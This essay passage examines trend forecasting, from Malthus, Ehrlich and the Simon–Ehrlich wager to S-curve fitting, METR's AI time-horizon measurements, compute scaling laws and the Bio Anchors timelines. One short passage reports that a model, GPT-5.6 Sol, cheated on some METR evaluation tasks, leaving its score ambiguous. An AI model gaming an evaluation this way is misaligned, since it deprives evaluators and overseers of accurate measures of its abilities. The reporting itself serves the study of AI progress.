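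Vaclav Smil (2005) makes a more basic criticism in *Limits to Growth Revisited*. He complains that the book was full of truisms, among them that exponential growth in material consumption can't go on forever, and doubts that even the keenest technological optimist ever thought it could. The hard part is predicting when that growth will end, which depends on the available substitutes.

### Famine forecasts and the Green Revolution

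In 1798, before forecasts of oil depletion, Thomas Malthus forecast hunger. He argued that population grows geometrically while food supply grows only arithmetically, so misery must eventually hold population down. According to ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a historian's blog, he was generalising from an unusual period in which Britain's death rates had begun to fall but its birth rates hadn't yet followed. Every society so far has gone through this phase of rapid growth only once. In 1960, scientists published a population formula that put doomsday on 13 November 2026 (DeGeurin, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

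The most famous modern version is *The Population Bomb*, which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published in 1968. Smithsonian Magazine quotes its opening claims that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate." Ehrlich ruled out in advance that any emergency programme could prevent the famines, so he can't use the defence that works for Report 9.

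The world death rate fell instead, from roughly 12 per thousand people around 1970 to under 8 by 2019. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts famine deaths at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 and at fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Famine deaths fell from an average of 1.3 million a year to less than 0.2 million, while the population more than doubled.

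Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) explains that these counts cover only famines that killed at least 100,000 people, and that the data suit general conclusions better than precise statistics. The counts also leave out chronic hunger. Meadows and colleagues thought malnutrition contributed to perhaps 10 to 20 million deaths a year around 1970, so a broad enough definition of starvation could bring a decade's toll to Ehrlich's hundreds of millions. His forecast would still be wrong, because he predicted a large increase and those deaths were already happening in 1968.

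Ehrlich missed the *Green Revolution*, which was already under way. In the 1960s farmers in Asia and Latin America began to plant new varieties of wheat and rice that gave much larger harvests when well watered and fertilised. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. According to *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*, cereal production tripled while the area under cultivation grew by only 30 percent, so each hectare produced about 2.3 times as much.

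Farmers had substituted seeds, fertiliser and irrigation for land. *The Role of Vegetable Genetic Resources in Nutrition Security and Vegetable Breeding* reports that wheat yields in developing countries rose by 208 percent between 1960 and 2000, or 2.8 percent a year. Better varieties added about 1 percent a year to wheat productivity worldwide, so other inputs accounted for much of the gain.

The same substitution made a forecast in *The Limits to Growth* wrong. Meadows and colleagues calculated that there would be a desperate shortage of farmland before 2000 if each person needed 0.4 hectares and the population kept growing as before. They knew that each doubling of yields would postpone the shortage by about 30 years, but warned that each doubling would cost more than the last. They noted that farmers had raised food production by 34 percent between 1951 and 1966, while annual investment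 in nitrogen fertiliser rose by 146 percent.

The agricultural economist Philip Pardey found that real food prices fell by more than 50 percent between 1960 and 2005, according to Stanford's *Food security experts review mixed outcomes of the Green Revolution*. Prices should have risen if that warning had been right. Using records of 600,000 births, von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020) found in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* that infant mortality also fell where the new seeds spread, by 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of spread.

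It is harder to say what would have happened without the new seeds. *Lessons From the Aftermaths* cites estimates that people would have had 11 to 13 percent fewer calories available. That would have caused much hunger, especially among the poor, but not obviously the hundreds of millions of deaths Ehrlich expected.

Famine also depends less on food supply than he assumed. The deadliest famine in the record, with about 30 million deaths, followed China's Great Leap Forward, a programme of forced collectivisation and industrialisation. The World Peace Foundation lists government policy, war and genocide alongside bad weather as triggers of famine. New famines have broken out only slightly less often since 1950 than before, and famine deaths have recently risen again, partly because of famine in Sudan. A forecaster who predicted global harvests perfectly would still have failed to predict most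 of this.

Acting on the wrong forecast did harm. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised more than 8 million people, some of whom had to accept the operation to get ration cards. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, points out that Ehrlich had supported coercive sterilisation in India. She writes that the policies were carried out, although the predicted mass starvation never came.

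### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The economist Julian Simon disagreed with Ehrlich about the effects of scarcity. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, recycle it or invent a replacement. Simon therefore considered human inventiveness the most important resource and expected raw materials to get cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he offered to bet on this and let Ehrlich choose the materials.

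Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again and correct for inflation. If the basket was worth more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if less, Ehrlich would. These terms favoured Ehrlich, who could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible losses had no limit.

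Marketplace (2025) recounts that over the decade the world's population grew by 800 million and the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. Chromium lost 40 percent of its value and tin 72 percent. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The result owed a lot to the choice of years, though Simon's supporters have treated it as proof ever since. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet over other periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Simon would have won only about 38 percent of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011. Some of the fall in metal prices in the 1980s also had little to do with inventiveness. The price of tin collapsed after an international scheme that had propped it up ran out of money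 in 1985.

Prices over a longer period fit Simon's view better. The economist Mark Perry found a clear downward trend, after inflation, in a broad index of commodity prices from 1934 to 2013. This is compatible with the 38 percent figure, because the index covers more than the five metals, and a few steep falls can outweigh many smaller rises. But it suggests that ten years of metal prices are a poor test of either theory, since booms, recessions and cartels can easily move prices more in a decade than depletion or invention does. Simon later lost a bet on the price of timber.

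Ehrlich complained that they had bet on the wrong thing. He said he had gone along with metals even though he regarded renewable resources as better indicators of the state of the planet. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet, on 15 trends over ten years. Among other things, they predicted a warmer climate, more carbon dioxide in the air, less cropland and smaller fish catches per person, and more deaths from AIDS.

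Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare, and most of the 15 trends were at best indirect measures of it. He compared the offer to predicting that athletes would do better at the next Olympics and being asked to bet on the condition of the track. Cropland per person, for example, falls when yields rise, and higher yields are how the Green Revolution fed people. But according to a later analysis by Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak, Simon would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, and some of those losses are harder to dismiss than cropland.

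### Resources without a price

Carbon dioxide is the clearest case. People who burn coal pay for the coal, but in most places they have paid nothing for adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. As the gas builds up, there is no rising price to make people use less or look for an alternative. *The Limits to Growth* put the growth of its atmospheric concentration at about 0.2 percent a year. The concentration has risen from about 325 parts per million in 1970 to more than 420, an average of roughly 0.5 percent a year.

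Substituting for a resource that has a price can worsen the depletion of resources that don't. Shale drilling relieved a shortage of oil, and the extra oil added carbon dioxide to the air. Fertiliser relieved a shortage of land, and much of it washes into rivers and lakes. The limit on excess nutrients is one of six environmental limits that humanity has already crossed, according to the newer Club of Rome study. Reason disputes how much that matters, citing an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, which found that most such limits have no global tipping point and that the damage is regional or local. That is a fair objection to a forecast of sudden planetary collapse, but it doesn't address the lack of a price for clean water.

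Governments can supply the missing incentive. After the Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phasing out the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers quickly replaced them. A forecaster looking only at the market for refrigerants would have had no reason to expect the substitutes.

Rising prices don't protect everyone from a shortage. When food is scarce, higher prices encourage farmers to grow more the next year, but people who can't afford food may starve before then.

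Substitution can also come too late. Meadows and colleagues modelled what would happen if the world gradually reduced its use of the pesticide DDT from 1970 and stopped in 2000. Because DDT takes years to move through soil, air and water into the sea, the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after use began to fall, and it did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

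## Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Hubbert could predict when American oil production would peak because he started from an estimate of how much oil there was. A forecaster who has only the growth record has to infer the limit from its shape. This works badly, because a curve that will level off looks almost exactly like an exponential until its growth has already slowed considerably.

### The logistic curve

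The standard S-curve is the *logistic curve*, also called a sigmoid. It describes a quantity y that grows at a rate r while it is small and levels off at a ceiling K:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

Dividing by y gives the relative growth rate, r(1 − y/K), which starts near r and falls to zero as y approaches K. The solution is

y(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the *inflection point*. At that moment y is at half its ceiling and is adding more per month than it ever will again.

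The logistic curve starts out like the exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the curve by this exponential gives 1 − y/K, so the percentage by which the curve has fallen below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached.

| Share of ceiling reached | Relative growth rate | Shortfall below the exponential | Initial doubling times left until the inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
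| 1% | 0.99r | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 0.95r | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 0.90r | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 0.75r | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.50r | 50% | 0 |

When a quantity on a logistic S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. If the quantity doubled every four months at first, the inflection point is still about 13 months away.

With perfect measurements, three readings would be enough to find the ceiling. If they are equally spaced in time,

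K = y₁·(y₁(y₀ + y₂) − 2y₀y₂)/(y₁² − y₀y₂)

In exponential growth y₁² equals y₀y₂. An S-curve is nearly exponential early on, so the denominator in the formula for the ceiling K is close to zero, and a small error in a reading changes K a lot. For example, a curve with a true ceiling of 100 can have readings of 2.70, 5.26 and 10, one doubling time apart. If the last reading is 2 percent too low, the formula gives a ceiling of 56. If it is 2 percent too high, the formula gives about 500, and if it is 3 percent too high, the formula gives no ceiling.

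Extra data points help surprisingly little when fitting an S-curve. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier picked a random S-curve, added random errors to points along it, and refitted the best S-curve as each new point arrived. The fitted curve was badly wrong throughout the exponential phase, was still wrong in the middle stretch with more than 40 points available, and settled on the right answer only when the data began to level off. This was an easy case, because the data did come from an S-curve. Crozier concludes that forecasters need knowledge of the system itself, such as what physically limits it.

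### The sigmoid fits of 2026

In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that the time horizon of leading models on software tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to the data: it has seen no slowdown, and with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also finds that the choice of tasks creates uncertainty of often a factor of two in both directions. A logistic curve doesn't fall that far below the exponential it first follows until it reaches its inflection point.

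Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the inflection had already happened. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, they fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025.

They also gave a reason to expect a plateau. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the *reasoning models*, which companies explicitly train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

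horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. Base and reasoning ability follow separate logistic curves over time, and reasoning ability is set to zero for models without it. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was about to level off when reasoning arrived and kept progress going, and progress will stall once reasoning levels off too, unless there is another breakthrough. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

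Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their average squared error in predicting the horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two-part model, logistic parts | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible parts (splines) | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponential parts | 2,875 |

This ranking is weak evidence for a slowdown. The errors are measured in units of time, so a curve that is off by half on a four-minute horizon is penalized almost nothing, and the latest few models largely decide the ranking. This put METR's exponential at a disadvantage, because METR had fitted it to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors.

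The two-part exponential in the bottom row becomes a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's 340. It did eight times worse, probably because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success and failure on individual tasks and then scored them on horizons. The results in the table may therefore depend more on the fitting methods than on how AI is progressing.

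Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and consider continued exponential growth plausible. Their later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still don't claim to make a rigorous forecast.

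### How later models compare

The single logistic curve failed almost at once. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, so one that passes near GPT-5 must level off below about five hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, on 19 December 2025. That was seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the preprint's list of models stops in November.

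On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) concluded that new models had effectively debunked the paper "in real time". Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast of transformative AI had also been too slow, had predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

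The two-part model remained viable a little longer because it still allowed for growth until the summer. February's twelve-hour result was well above both its projection and METR's seven-month doubling, so it didn't favour either forecast. The two forecasts diverged only in July.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and uses longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, raised the possibility of a return to seven-month doublings by the end of the year, but there is no sign of that yet.

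Doubling every seven months from GPT-5 would have led to about ten hours by November. This exponential forecast was too low, as was the single logistic curve. The 40-hour figure is about four times the forecast and eight times the logistic curve's ceiling, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since GPT-5.

A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection, so in the two-part model base ability could not have more than doubled since November 2024. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives some evidence on base ability alone, because it covers tasks that the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. It puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Even if the best model in April was already at 7 minutes, the horizon has more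 than doubled within the year. The estimate is uncertain because Astra can do nearly all of those tasks, and training a model to reason may also improve its answers without reasoning. Even so, the result fits poorly with a plateau in base ability.

The idea that reasoning models follow their own trend has held up better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and scored each on later models left out of the fit. On three measures, including the time horizon, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On the fourth, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, one straight line was enough. None of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the test could not have shown that a plateau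 fitted better.

### Does knowing that a trend must end help?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but he objects to treating this as a reason to expect it soon. For years, the United Nations wrongly projected that falling birth rates would steady, and energy forecasters wrongly projected that growth in solar power would level off. He argues that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it.

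For people without that understanding he suggests *Lindy's law*, which is to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that we are probably observing it at some random point in its life. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is then

s/(T + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so T is 7 and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent.

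The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI's analysis suggests that this happened when reasoning models arrived. The o1 preview came out in September 2024, about 20 months before his essay. Starting the count there raises the chance of another change within two years to 55 percent, although that change could also be a further acceleration.

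Marcus argues against assuming that exponential growth will continue. After METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 16 hours in May 2026, he applied his trillion-pound baby analogy to the time horizon as well as to revenue, and quoted a joke forecast in which the horizon reaches 580 times the age of the universe. He writes that very few exponential processes go on indefinitely. Energy or chips might run short, companies might be training models too narrowly for the tests, and methods that rely on checking answers automatically might not work for less formal problems.

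The joke exposes a flaw in Lindy's law. If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 580 times the age of the universe in about 17 years, and Lindy's law gives the trend a 29 percent chance of lasting that long. That is absurd, if only because nobody could measure how long a person would need for such a task. Alexander recommends the rule only for cases of true ignorance, and we know enough about this trend to do better.

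The baby is a poor guide for a different reason. We know its weight will stop doubling because we know what adults weigh. Someone who knew only that a baby had doubled its weight in four months could still use Lindy's law, which gives the doubling less than a 3 percent chance of lasting until the twelfth birthday. We don't know the corresponding limit for AI. Marcus lists possible limits without estimating when any of them would take effect, so his argument fits a horizon that stalls at 16 hours as well as one that stalls at 16,000.

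He may be right about less formal problems. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and in one of them models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. But this is one low score, and repeated tests would be needed to show whether the ability is growing.

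### Stacked S-curves

A trend can also outlast the technologies that produce it. Suppose a new technology arrives every five years and follows its own logistic curve to a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one. As long as successors keep arriving, the total grows tenfold every five years, a doubling time of 18 months, even though each technology levels off.

Alexander's example is the airspeed record. Piston-engined aircraft reached 755 km/h in 1939 and never went much faster, because their propeller tips were approaching the speed of sound. Jet engines then took over, and in 1976 an SR-71, whose engines worked largely as ramjets at top speed, reached 3,530 km/h. The record doubled about every 17 years across these changes of engine.

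An engineer in 1939 could have known why propellers were near their limit and still have been wrong about how fast aircraft would become. But someone who extended the speed trend in 1976 would also have been wrong. They would have expected aircraft to reach about 28,000 km/h by 2026, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit, yet the SR-71's record still stands. Alexander says the trend ended because there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to build anything better.

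The model of Ge and colleagues is also a stack, but its parts are multiplied together. They prove that a product of several equally steep logistic curves, with evenly spaced inflection points, first grows exponentially and levels off after the last inflection. In between, the relative growth rate drops each time one of the curves levels off, so growth in this simplified version can only slow down. The doubling time of AI's time horizon, however, has shortened from seven months to about four. Their fitted model can speed up for a while when reasoning arrives, but it also needs a new technology to keep growing. They say that people who know the field are the ones to judge whether one is coming.

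### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A line on a chart can flatten because AI has stopped improving or because the test has become too easy. On a test with a maximum score, it will flatten even if AI goes on improving exponentially. METR assumes that a model with time horizon h completes a task of human length τ with probability

p = 1/(1 + (τ/h)^β)

where β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h grows exponentially at a rate g, then

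dp/dt = βg·p·(1 − p)

which is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. For example, let β be 1 and let every task take a person one hour. A model with a one-hour horizon scores 50 percent. If horizons double every four months, the best model a year later has an eight-hour horizon and scores 89 percent. In the following year the horizon grows eightfold again, but the score only rises to 98 percent.

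A time horizon has no maximum, but METR can estimate it only if the model fails some of the tasks. By early 2026, few of the tasks were still hard enough for the best models to fail. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with either a plateau or more than three doublings.

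In June METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The lowest figure is slightly below that of Opus 4.6, so anyone who plotted only that figure would have seen a plateau.

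Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for such errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But a doubling time estimated over several years would also change little if growth had slowed only in the last few months.

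Even with enough hard tasks, measuring AI ability by task length can distort the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so steady improvement raises the time horizon quickly over that range. If difficulty rose unusually steeply at some length above 30 hours, the same steady improvement would look like a plateau. They don't dispute the exponential trend so far, but see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same pattern.

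## Extrapolating computing power

Training compute is measured in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), a unit that is the same for a model from 2012 as for one from 2026. Unlike a test, it can't run out of hard tasks, and unlike a time horizon, it doesn't depend on which tasks METR has collected. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval is four- to sixfold growth a year, which is narrow for this subject. Most of the growth comes from spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023.

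### From compute to loss

Compute also has a well-measured link to what training produces. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates loss to the size of the training run. The best known, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, has the form

L = E + a·N^(−0.34) + b·D^(−0.28)

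where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the number of tokens it learns from, and a and b are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large the model, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a hundredfold increase is enough to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. That shrinks the second term by 54 percent and the third by 48 percent. Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore roughly halves the part of the loss that training can remove.

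A forecaster who extends the compute trend can predict a model's loss fairly well, but still needs a way to estimate from that loss what useful work the model can do, which is what people pay for. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the formula that predicts it from compute doesn't show whether a model can fix a bug or plan an experiment.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates when a developer could afford the compute to train a transformative model. It does this by comparing AI models with brains rather than extrapolating loss.

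The first step is to estimate how much compute that would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, the "anchors", and gave each a weight. These are the central values, as Epoch AI summarises them:

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
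| Brain-like computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are much too low. "Horizon" here means how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped, and a longer horizon means more training compute. The short horizon runs from a second to 17 minutes, the medium one up to 12 days and the long one up to 32 years.

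The next three steps estimate how fast that compute becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year after 2025.

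Finally, Cotra calculated the probability for each year that affordable compute exceeds the requirement. That probability is about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### How one growth rate moved the date

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) argues that Cotra was right about most of the hard parts, including the importance of compute and the boom in data centres, but that one wrong estimate made her forecast inaccurate. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent.

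By his figures, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. If R is the compute required, C the compute used today and g the yearly growth factor, the wait in years is

T = log(R/C) / log(g)

Alexander puts the distance from 2020's models to the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². His figures imply that Cotra expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold a year, against an actual 3.6-fold. Correcting one rate at a time gives:

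| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth per year | Date reached, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Both as expected | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's median because she assumed spending would slow down after 2025. Algorithms account for most of the correction, as Alexander says.

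An error in the estimated computing requirement matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the requirement were a thousand times too high, the forecast date would be 5.4 years too late at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than three years too late at 10.7-fold. Yet *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out in 2022 that Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on the growth rates. She had said so herself, adding that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

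Cotra's main evidence was one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, halved every 16 months over seven years, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She lowered this to about 30 percent, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test than on a transformative task. Later research found that algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy, so even the unadjusted 68 percent would have been far too low.

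Some people noticed the weakness before the outcome was known. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers, although his main objection was about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra should have treated the growth rates as uncertain instead of fixing each at one value. That would have widened the range of dates. Her model assigned less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

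The corrected date should also be treated with caution. Alexander cites a recalculation by John Crox, who updated Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors and got 2030. But faster growth in effective compute only moved that model's date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the compute requirement by a factor of 5,000, on the grounds that the AI systems of 2024 could already do a few percent of AI research. The 2030 date is still a forecast, and although Cotra's growth rates were clearly too slow, the compute requirement is still a guess.

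### Did social pressure shape the answer?

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress might not have changed Cotra's forecast. In the commenter's view, the people around Cotra had more or less settled on a respectable date in advance. If one input had pointed to 2030, she would have adjusted others, without intending to deceive, until the answer looked reasonable. The commenter's evidence is that Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, in the same direction as opinion around her, while attributing the change mostly to reflection and conversation.

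Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust the rate for algorithms because only one study of the subject existed. This is slightly overstated, since Cotra knew of a second study but chose not to examine it in detail. The model also had room for an earlier date in other ways. The commenter answered that the 2022 update contained about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which simply raised the rate for algorithms. One of them lowered the bar to an AI that automated most AI research.

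That shows Cotra could have reached a different answer, which is true of almost any model with this many judgements, but it doesn't explain why she reached the one she did. The commenter concedes that the theory is hard to falsify. It would be more useful to check whether people outside her circle made the same mistake.

### The Direct Approach and the forecasters

Other forecasters' errors were often larger. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the superforecasters' median estimates into Cotra's model and gets a date of about 2090. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, at least for image recognition, but they expected spending on the largest training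 run to double only every 8.4 years. They put that spending at $35 million in 2024, although Epoch AI estimated that it was already about $60 million in 2023.

The same thing happened with a model that has no brains in it. In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which starts from the scaling law. The removable loss, L − E, measures how far a model's text differs from human text, per token. A perfect judge who reads the text token by token gathers evidence at that rate and can tell the two apart after about

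k = c/(L − E)

tokens, where c depends on how sure the judge has to be. As loss falls, k rises. Human judges are slower, and Epoch AI guessed that they need about 53 times as many tokens. Once even an expert would have to read more than the length of a scientific paper to tell the difference, the model can presumably do the work of writing one. The scaling law then gives the compute required.

This method links loss to usefulness more directly than a comparison with nematodes does, but it depends on guesses. The factor of 53 came from an internal poll, and the scaling law comes from internet text rather than research text. Epoch AI treats the result as a rough upper limit, since developers may find a way to automate research that takes less computing power than imitating human text this closely.

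Hadshar also ran this model with the tournament's estimates:

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34 to 91% | 6 to 11% | 6 to 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the forecasters' figures for spending are averages up to 2050. Even so, training costs have since risen by about 250 percent a year, so every forecast in the table was too low for the first few years. Epoch AI later raised its growth estimates and made other revisions, which moved its median to 2029.

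The superforecasters did not work for Cotra's employer, so pressure there can't explain their numbers, though they may have shared a wider sense of what was reasonable. Many of them took current costs and applied a modest multiplier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers and found that individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, but on four AI benchmarks the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of only 9.7 percent.

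With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35 percent chance that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. But the median superforecaster gave only a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI itself by that year, which the survey defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent. They evidently doubted that enough compute would lead to such growth, and correcting the growth rate of compute cannot settle whether it would.

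### If compute growth slows

The fivefold annual growth in training compute could slow soon. Part of the growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies' computing power has also been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which is possible only while others hold most of the chips. As the leading companies' share rises, their growth will depend more on total chip production, and Epoch AI notes that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

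Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithmic multiplier A. If ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute, then

g_Y = ε · (g_C + g_A)

where each g is a growth rate. The multiplier A grows because researchers run experiments, which also take compute. If X is the compute for experiments,

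dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · X^λ

A positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to X^λ/A^β. This can be steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so that λ·g_X = β·g_A, or g_A = (λ/β)·g_X. If compute for training and for experiments both grow at the rate g, then

g_Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g

If compute growth halves, growth in the horizon halves too, because slower compute growth also slows the discovery of better algorithms. At the estimated values of 0.45 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute.

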